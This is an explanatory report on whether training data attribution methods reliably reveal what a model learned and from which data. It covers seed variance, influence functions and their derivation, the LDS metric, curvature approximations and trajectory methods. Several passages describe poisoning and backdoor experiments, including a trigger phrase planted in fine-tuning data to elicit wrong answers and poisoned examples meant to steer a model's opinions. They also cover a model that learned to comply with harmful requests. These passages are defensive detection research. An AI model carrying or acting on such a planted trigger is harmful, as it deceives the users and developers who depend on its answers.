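# Whether training data attribution can show what a model really learned, and from which data

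## What attribution measures and why its stability is in question

Training data attribution is a family of methods for tracing a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the data that shaped it. Each method scores every training example, or every group of examples, for its effect on a chosen behaviour. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to early work on linear regression, where statisticians wanted to know how far one stray data point could pull a fitted line. Researchers now apply attribution to language models with billions of parameters, and the scores they get often change when they repeat the training, alter the model or switch to another attribution method.

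That instability puts two kinds of claim in doubt. One is about data, that the model learned a behaviour from particular examples. The other is about the inside of the model, that it learned particular features, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. Developers could know which documents produced a behaviour and still not know how the network represents it. The claim about data is also causal. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data that shaped a model's behaviour from sources that merely support its output. For example, an encyclopedia article can confirm a model's answer without having helped produce it.

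### Why the same data can give different models

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them on a set of examples, such as labelled photographs or passages of text whose next word the network has to predict. A loss function turns each prediction into a number that is small when the prediction is good. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

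new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets the length of each step. Training takes many thousands of these steps to get from random initial weights to the finished model.

A random-number generator sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore describe the dataset as fixing a probability distribution over possible models, from which each training run draws one. Small differences at the start can have large effects, because every gradient depends on where the earlier steps left the parameters. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the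 starting parameters can make two networks' predictions disagree as much as changing the seed does, although he found that this depends on how long training lasts.

Jordan also measured how much the seed affects the trained model. He trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and repeated each configuration 60,000 times, changing only the seed. In the longest configuration, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Even that small spread was mostly luck with the particular test images, since the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02%. Results on some individual images varied much more between runs. One image got the right label in 36.2% of runs, and another in 60.7%. The seed can therefore strongly affect a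 model's answer to a particular question, which is usually what attribution is about, even when it barely changes overall accuracy.

Language models show a similar unevenness. To study it, *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It reported mostly consistent training, with a few outlying runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models from this collection. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000, models with different seeds grew less alike even as each became better at predicting text. The larger models later grew more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Predictions for frequent words and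 function words such as "the" were much the same under every seed. Rare words and content words diverged most, so tracing a rare fact to its source means explaining the predictions that vary most with the seed.

### From removing one example to predicting the removal of many

An attribution begins with a query, the input whose model output one wants to trace back, and with some measurement of that output, such as the probability of the correct answer. The most basic score is leave-one-out influence, the change in the measurement when one removes a single training example and trains again:

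influence of an example = measurement with the full dataset − measurement without that example

Linear regression is the clearest case, and Hammoudeh and Lowd use it in their survey. Suppose that all the data points lie near the line y = 2x except for one at x = 5, y = 1.2. A least-squares line through all the points fits nearly all of them badly. Without the stray point, the fit returns to y = 2x. The stray point's influence on the prediction at a given x is the gap between the two lines there. Least squares has one best line for each dataset, so the gap has one value.

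A neural network trained twice on the same data can give different predictions. In Jordan's example, 36.2% of runs classify a particular image correctly, so the probability that one of two runs gets it right and the other gets it wrong is 2 × 0.362 × 0.638, or about 46%. A researcher who deleted one training photograph, retrained with a new seed and saw the answer change would therefore learn almost nothing about the photograph's effect. The researcher could hold the seed and data order fixed or average over many runs, but these two methods measure different things.

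The other obstacle is the amount of computation required, since exact leave-one-out scores for a million examples would take a million further training runs. Practical methods estimate the scores instead. Influence functions, for instance, use a formula to estimate from the finished model how it would change if an example's weight changed slightly. The usual check on such estimates is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). They reasoned that good scores should predict the effect of training on a different selection of the data. For each of many random subsets, the check adds up the scores of the examples in the subset to get a predicted effect, then retrains on the subset to measure the actual effect. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, averaged over queries.

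Suppose an attribution method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 5, 3, 2 and 0 for some query. Removing any two of them should then lower the model's result on that query by the sum of their scores.

| Pair removed | Predicted drop | Drop after retraining | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
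| C and D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The method reverses the order of the top two pairs and orders the rest correctly, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. A perfect ordering would score 1, and a useless one would score around 0.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predicted and observed drops, so predictions that were all a hundred times too large would not lower it. The observed drops come from training runs with different random seeds. Park and colleagues treat the retrained model's output as a fixed number to keep the definition simple, but in practice it varies, so a low LDS can come from noise in the retraining as well as from bad attribution scores.

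### Features and feature bases

For any input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives a common working definition of a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes as a direction in its activations. Under this definition, the activations are a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present. A feature basis is a set of features used to decompose a network's activations in this way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other researchers who use "feature" for single neurons or for components of a circuit.

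### What people want such claims for

The most direct use of attribution is debugging. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that had started to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The change happened during a late stage of training, and the version from just before that stage refused such requests. The training data for the stage consisted of 378,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers expressed both the change in behaviour and each training example as directions in the model's activations, then ranked the examples by how well the directions matched. In many of the top-ranked examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 examples and retraining cut the harmful responses by 63%,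 while swapping the two answers in the top-ranked examples cut them by 78%. The retraining makes this persuasive, because a ranking by itself could reflect mere resemblance.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with a related model, OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned it with little compute on about 25,000 examples. For each of seven behaviours, they ranked the examples by several methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal of harmful requests was the clear exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours.

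One of their methods did work in a control experiment. Mixing risky financial advice into harmless data made the model give broadly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, and removing the examples picked out by a language-model judge brought the rate to zero. Removing those picked out by an influence-function method only lowered it to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% for random removal. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model an assistant persona with these habits, and that fine-tuning only brought it out. If they are right, the claim that "the model learned this from these examples" fails for such habits because there may be no small set of examples in the fine-tuning data that accounts for them.

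Safety auditors have a similar interest, with higher stakes. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, traced a language model's performance on biosecurity questions to individual tokens (words or pieces of words) in its fine-tuning data. Filtering out the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. An auditor might also look for data that an attacker has planted. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method finds poisoned examples meant to steer the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model.

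Then there is money. Authors and musicians whose work goes into training sets would like credit and payment in proportion to their contribution, and for that the size of a score matters as well as its rank. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, model a music platform that pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty tied to the attribution score of the creator's catalogue. Their benchmark royalty rate is

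royalty rate = informativeness ÷ the creator's aversion to risk

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. Informativeness is the slope of the true contribution against the measured score, which is 1 when the score predicts the contribution perfectly and 0 when it carries no information. To estimate it they trained an audio model on 22 catalogues and left out one catalogue at a time. Two attribution methods could rank the creators alike and still differ by orders of magnitude in the scores that set the payment, a fault that the LDS cannot detect. For 6 of the 22 creators, one method's slope was negative, so that higher scores went with smaller contributions. At the current level of noise, the benchmark favours fixed fees for nearly everyone. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds a warning about the law: attribution scores alone establish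 neither copying nor a right to compensation.

### The sceptical argument

The case against reading attribution as a record of what a model learned has four steps. This report reconstructs it from complaints that appear separately in the literature.

1. A fact about what a model really learned should not depend on arbitrary choices.
2. Attribution results vary with the seed, the architecture and the approximation method.
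3. Those choices are arbitrary.
4. So attribution does not reveal facts about what a model really learned.

Premise 2, that attribution scores vary, has the most direct evidence. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. The same image got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports greater instability in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a task. Across three seeds with identical settings, a score based on direction and a score based on magnitude each beat chance on two seeds, but not on the same two. One of those results did not hold on a fresh batch of outputs from the same trained model, falling from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd list architecture, the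 seed, the training algorithm and the rest of the dataset among the things that can significantly change an example's influence.

The approximation method may matter more than any of these. Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on the same task, fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2, and checked them against 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, had an LDS of 0.983, while SOURCE, which approximates that calculation in segments, had an LDS of 0.387. EK-FAC and TrackStar, two influence-function methods that use a single saved model, scored 0.257 and 0.184.

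Claims about features have a similar problem. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. For one large autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders.

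A defender of attribution can answer premise 2 by measuring the influence of larger units of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked how much whole domains of text contributed at each stage of training and found broadly the same pattern across seeds, except in one run where training had gone wrong. But grouping data can improve stability only slightly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic tables, compared scores for single training tasks with scores for the mechanisms that generated those tasks. Grouping raised a measure of stability across seeds and saved versions of the model from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions, and from 0.70 to 0.72 for a method based on similar representations. Methods that are stable by this measure can still give different results for which tasks mattered.

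Premise 1 conflates two ways of depending on a choice. The seed and the architecture help to make the model, while the approximation method only measures it. If a coin toss decides which of two textbooks a student reads, she still learned algebra from the one she read. Similarly, a model may have learned from one set of documents in one training run and from a different set in another, and these could both be real facts. A sceptic can reply that people who say what a model "really learned" from its data usually mean something more durable than the history of one run. Neither argument defends a score that changes when the model and its history stay fixed and only the formula is different.

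Premise 3, that the choices are arbitrary, holds for the seed, since nobody has a reason to prefer seed 1 to seed 2, but engineers do have reasons for choosing an architecture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement between methods arises because they answer different what-if questions, such as what would happen after removing an example or after giving it slightly more weight. They compared rankings on a simple model where they could calculate the answers exactly, and the rankings still differed. On this view, a user who knows which question matters has a reason to pick one method over another. The four results on GPT-2 don't show whether this explanation is right, because a method with a low LDS predicts retraining poorly but could be either a bad approximation of retraining or a good calculation of something else. In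 either case, someone who wants to predict the effect of retraining, and has enough compute, has a good reason to choose the method that scores 0.983.

The inference from these premises can also be challenged, because results that vary may still have something in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this in sparse autoencoders. Features that failed to reappear under a new seed often reflected a small set of dimensions that did reappear, but that each autoencoder had divided up differently. For training data, the obvious thing to look for across seeds is an example's average effect, but the average is only one way to summarize those effects. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The averages are equal, but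 a developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, and one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

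## Influence as the answer to a specified what-if question

Two attribution methods can disagree about the same model because one is inaccurate or because they answer different what-if questions. Influence functions illustrate the difference well because many other methods simplify or extend them.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

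J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. Training then minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the position of the minimum, θ(ε), depends on ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H × (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here H is the Hessian of J at θ*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives the rate at which the parameters respond to the extra weight:

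dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. If the parameters respond in a straight line over that distance, then for any measurement m of the model's behaviour

change in m on removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The ᵀ marks a dot product. Reading from the right, the example's gradient gives the direction of its pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian lets them move far where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep, and ∇m converts the movement into a change in behaviour. (Leave-one-out influence subtracts in the other order, so it has the opposite sign.)

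The derivation rests on three assumptions. Training must have converged, or the gradient would not be zero. The Hessian must be invertible, which rules out directions with no curvature. The loss must have a single minimum, since otherwise retraining without z could end far from θ*. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies all three, but neural networks usually satisfy none, because they tend to have many equally good minima and developers often stop training early.

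Even where the assumptions hold, the straight line is an approximation. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the training data are 0, 0 and 6, and the loss is half the squared difference between θ and each number. The best θ is the mean, 2. Removing the 6 moves the mean to 0, a change of −2. In the formula, N is 3, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, so the predicted change is −4/3. For a mean of N numbers, the formula always underestimates the size of the true change by a fraction 1/N, which is a third here and 0.1% for a thousand numbers.

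The estimate falls short because removing the 6 also removes its share of the curvature, while the formula uses the curvature of all three points. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by recomputing the Hessian without the removed example and taking one step of Newton's method, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation. In the three-point case, the correction multiplies −4/3 by 3/2 and gives exactly −2. They tested it on logistic regression with image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes, while the corrected ones stayed close to the results of refitting. The difference was largest when there were many parameters relative to the number of examples. These models were convex, so the correction addresses only the straight-line error, not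 the problem of multiple minima.

The formula can fail worse than this on the same three numbers. Suppose the query's correct answer is 2 and the measurement is half the squared error, ½(θ − 2)². The model already predicts 2, so the slope of the measurement is zero and the formula gives every training example an influence of zero. But removing the 6 raises the measurement from 0 to 2, and removing one of the zeros raises it to ½. A better estimate of the parameter change doesn't help, because the formula multiplies it by the zero slope. Zero is the correct rate at which the loss responds to a tiny change in the weight of the 6, but it is a bad prediction of the effect of removing the 6 entirely.

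### The three choices behind a score

Li and colleagues generalize this point by arguing that an example's influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the data, and the retraining process that produces the new model. These three choices make up the counterfactual specification. Influence is then the expected difference in that behaviour between the new model and the actual one, and approximation error is the difference between an estimate and that value. They classify the main families of methods as follows.

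| Method | Behaviour measured | Change to the data | Retraining imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear layer on fixed features | Add an artificial loss that ignores the label | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example extra weight | One gradient step |
| Trajectory methods | Loss on the query | Give the example extra weight | Effects added up along the training run |
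| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example slightly more weight | Re-optimization near the finished model |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour | Remove the example | Full retraining |

The first row shows how easily a measure can qualify as an exact answer. Suppose one freezes a network's features and takes a gradient step that raises the output on a training example, whatever its label. The output on the query then rises by the step size times the dot product of the two feature lists. Feature similarity therefore exactly measures the influence of this step, although few people want to know that. Li and colleagues found that feature similarity did little better than chance at finding mislabelled photographs, a task that depends on the label.

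The simple model was a regularized logistic regression trained on 20,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They ranked 1,000 candidate examples for each of 1,000 queries, changing one choice at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
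| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and five | 0.957 |
| Retraining | One gradient step and inverse-Hessian re-optimization | 0.043 |

The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class, and the hard margin subtracts the highest score among the other classes. An example can raise the correct class's logit and a rival's equally, leaving the loss unchanged, so ranking examples by logit can give a different order from ranking them by loss. The soft margin is a strictly monotonic transformation of the loss, so it gives the same order as the loss when each example has one retrained model. Averages over many random runs could still be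 ordered differently, because averaging a transformed quantity is not the same as transforming its average.

The re-optimization score in the last row came from the inverse-Hessian formula with a small constant added to the Hessian, so it was not an exact influence like the others. The two rankings in that row were also more similar than 0.043 suggests, since their top 5% shared 38% of examples, against 5% by chance. The other rows still show that exact influences can disagree. In a small convolutional network, removing an example and giving it extra weight produced nearly unrelated rankings, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06.

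The choice of which behaviour to measure can affect whether attribution finds the responsible data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase in a particular context came with a wrong answer. They then searched for these poisoned examples with TracIn, a trajectory method, and compared several measures of the model's behaviour. Using the logit of the answer token, TracIn scored 0.872 for retrieval, compared with 0.105 for a random ranking. Using the average loss over the whole response, it scored 0.481, and using the loss on the explanation alone, it did no better than chance. Removing the top 10% of examples in the answer-token ranking and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% achieved by removing all the poisoned examples. The poison acted through a single answer token,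 and averaging over a long response diluted its signal.

An attribution method's performance depends on more than a well-chosen behaviour, however. In a search for mislabelled photographs, switching from the loss to the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered that of an influence-function method from 0.535 to 0.421. If the match between behaviour and task alone mattered, both scores should have risen.

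### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

For several years researchers took poor agreement with retraining as a sign that influence functions did not work in deep learning. The best-known evidence came from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). They could compute the Hessian exactly for a tiny network that classified iris flowers. The influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the network had weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images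 they tried.

The ImageNet result also raised doubts about the retraining used as the reference. To measure the effect of removing an example, Basu and colleagues trained the finished model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without it. Two more epochs with all the data lowered the loss on one of the two test images by 0.679, so extra training alone could outweigh the effect of a missing photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and also questioned how researchers validate influence functions.

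Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out where the disagreement comes from. They split the gap between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining normally begins from the initial random weights, whereas the formula describes an adjustment of the finished model. With many minima, the two can end in different places.
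2. Practical versions add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse. This "damping" has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the one removed.
4. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
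5. The computer only approximates the inverse-Hessian calculation.

In every kind of neural network they tried, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. Those three are differences between two what-if questions, and only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense. Bae and colleagues therefore wrote down the question that the practical formula does fit, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimize

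average change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained parameters

where ε = 1/N corresponds to removing z. The first term measures change by a Bregman divergence, the loss at the new prediction minus its straight-line extrapolation from the old one. For half the squared error, this comes to half the squared difference between the two predictions, and the original label drops out. The whole expression describes how the model would change if it had to do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they are now.

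This repairs the derivation because, when ε is zero, both penalties are zero and the trained parameters minimize the expression whether or not training had converged. The curvature at that point is exactly G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that never has negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the model's outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result of substituting G + λI for the Hessian as the exact influence on a different object, not an approximation. That is true of the rate of change at ε = 0, but predicting the effect of a full removal still involves the straight-line error. For the mean of 0, 0 and 6 without damping, the PBRF and retraining both give −2, but the formula still gives −4/3.

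Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the formula's predictions for handwritten digits with three references. The numbers are rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
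| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, each correlation is rough, but the difference between the first column and the last is too large and consistent to be noise. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question and are not fragile. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this view for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) follows it by checking its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining.

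One objection is that the PBRF came after the formula and was built to fit it. Feature similarity also answers some question exactly, and nobody defends it on that ground. The PBRF is easier to defend, because a developer looking for mislabelled examples wants to know which ones the finished model distorts its predictions to fit, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF finds them. But someone who wants to know whether a model would have acquired a behaviour if a document had never been in its training data needs the correlations in the first column, which are around zero.

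### Gradient similarity, curvature and damping

The simplest gradient method leaves out the Hessian and scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. This score gives the first-order effect on the query of one gradient step on the example. The score also depends on the units of the parameters, which have no effect on what the model computes. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 2), so their scores are 3 and 2. If the second parameter is rewritten in units ten times as large, its numerical value falls to a tenth and slopes with respect to it become ten times as steep, but every prediction stays the same. The query's gradient becomes (1, 10) and B's becomes (0, 20), so B now scores 200 and A still scores 3.

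The inverse Hessian cancels the change of units. In general, if θ = Aφ for an invertible matrix A, each gradient g becomes Aᵀg and the Hessian becomes AᵀHA. The score in the new parameters is

(Aᵀg_q)ᵀ (AᵀHA)⁻¹ (Aᵀg_z) = g_qᵀ A A⁻¹ H⁻¹ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Aᵀ g_z = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

which is the score in the old ones. If the original Hessian in the example is the identity matrix, the new one has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so the scores are 3/1 = 3 and 200/100 = 2, as before.

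The dot product is still valid for a gradient step, because gradient descent also depends on the units. A step taken in φ moves the model differently from a step taken in θ. But this dependence makes the dot product a poor measure of anything that should depend only on the function the model computes and the data it has to fit.

Damping makes the ranking depend on units again. With λ = 1 in both sets of units, A scores 1.5 before and after the change, while B rises from 1 to about 1.98 and overtakes A. As λ grows, G + λI becomes more like a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product. Damping therefore connects the two methods in the last row of the FashionMNIST comparison.

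The Hessian is also far too large to compute. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Hessian has a trillion entries. The usual shortcut is K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) breaks K-FAC into three simplifications. First, it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. Second, it ignores interactions between layers. Third, it treats the activations entering a layer as independent of the gradients flowing back, so two matrices of a million entries each can replace the one with a trillion. This third simplification loses information whenever the inputs that activate a layer most strongly are also the ones with the largest errors.

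K-FAC's two small matrices imply a set of directions and a curvature along each. EK-FAC keeps the directions and remeasures the curvature along them, which takes one more pass through the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026). It cannot correct directions that are wrong. Hong and colleagues tested the simplifications on small networks that classify tiny images of digits, varying depth, width and length of training. Better approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. A more accurate Hessian might not have improved the scores, since the influence formula's assumptions fail anyway.

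TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, reduces computation in another way. It compresses each gradient into a much shorter list by random projection, then applies a formula much like the influence function to the short lists. The behaviour it measures is the log-odds of the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that methods of this family depend heavily on settings that papers often leave at their defaults. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The paper also explained why TRAK had seemed to get worse with longer projected lists, even though they keep more information. Longer lists bring the curvature matrix closer to having no inverse, so they need more damping, and with enough of it they do better. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026)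 likewise found, for image generators, that the length of the lists hardly mattered while λ was critical.

Choosing λ by its LDS requires retraining many models, which these methods are meant to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose it without retraining. Until such a procedure is standard, published differences between two methods may partly reflect different choices of λ.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how much crude curvature approximations worsen attribution. Its method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it over a few hundred iterations, approaching the result the damped formula would give with the full Gauss–Newton matrix. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over models trained with different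 seeds often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional image classifier, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

They also found that stopping the standard iterative solver after k steps of size α is roughly the same as adding 1/(αk) to the damping λ. For example, 100 steps of size 0.01 add about 1. Stopping early to save time therefore increases the damping unintentionally. This most affects directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and discarding those directions lowered the LDS.

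### Following the training run

Trajectory methods estimate the effect of leaving an example out of a particular step of a particular training run, so they don't assume that training converged to a minimum. Leaving the example out shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the example's gradient. Each later step then multiplies the shift by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H the Hessian at that step. In a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.8, so about 11% of the shift remains after ten steps. In a flat direction, all of it remains. The predicted change in the query's loss is the dot product of the query's gradient with the shift that remains at the end of training. MAGIC keeps the (I − ηH) factors, while TracIn leaves them out and adds up gradient dot products at saved checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.

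In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors in this calculation. Their reference was a repeat of the training run that left the example out of one step and kept everything else the same. The largest avoidable error arose because existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the two versions by their rank correlation with the reference.

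| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The old formula was meant to predict the same quantity but used the wrong update rule, so these gains come from correcting a mistake. The method is still unreliable at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that each step's response is linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left, so scores for examples seen early in a long run are the least trustworthy. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation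 with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could at least identify which scores to distrust.

### Certificates of stability

Another response to instability is to prove a limit on it. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) compute an interval around each TRAK score that should contain the score for every training distribution within a given distance of the actual one. If the intervals of two examples do not overlap, their ranking is certified, meaning that no change in the data within that distance can reverse it.

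When they used ordinary distances between feature lists, they could certify none of the pairs for an image classifier. TRAK divides by the variance of the features in each direction, and the largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest, so a tiny change in a low-variance direction could greatly change a score. They then measured distance in units of the features' variation, so that a change in a low-variance direction counts as large. Worst-case sensitivity fell by a factor of 76, and they certified 68.7% of pairs.

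Part of the improvement comes from changing the question, because a given distance under the new measure allows a different set of changes to the data than the same distance under the old one. The certified share also depends on the distance allowed. The experiment trained only the last layer of the network, 5,130 parameters on top of fixed features, so it avoided the many minima that make deep networks difficult. A certified ranking can also be wrong. For example, a method that scored examples by their length would be perfectly stable under retraining but would not measure influence.

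### Which disagreements are errors

When two methods give different rankings under the same specification, at least one of them is wrong. Sources of such errors include K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values and the use of a gradient-descent formula for a model trained with AdamW. To find out which method is wrong, one needs to compare each with a reference computed under the same specification, such as the one Deng and colleagues had.

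A gradient dot product and an influence function can disagree without either being wrong, and so can scores for the loss and for the logit. Results can also differ between retraining from random weights and adjusting the finished model, because these are different processes. Better computation will not make such results agree, so a user can only choose between them. The poisoned science questions show how much that choice can matter.

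Whether some disagreements count as errors depends on what the user wanted to know. The influence function's −4/3 is the exact rate of change, scaled to the weight of one example, but it underestimates the effect of deletion. Damping is part of the question if the user accepts the PBRF as the target, but it is a source of error if the goal is to predict retraining. Tuning λ for the highest LDS means choosing, from a family of what-if questions about small adjustments, the one whose answer happens to track retraining best.

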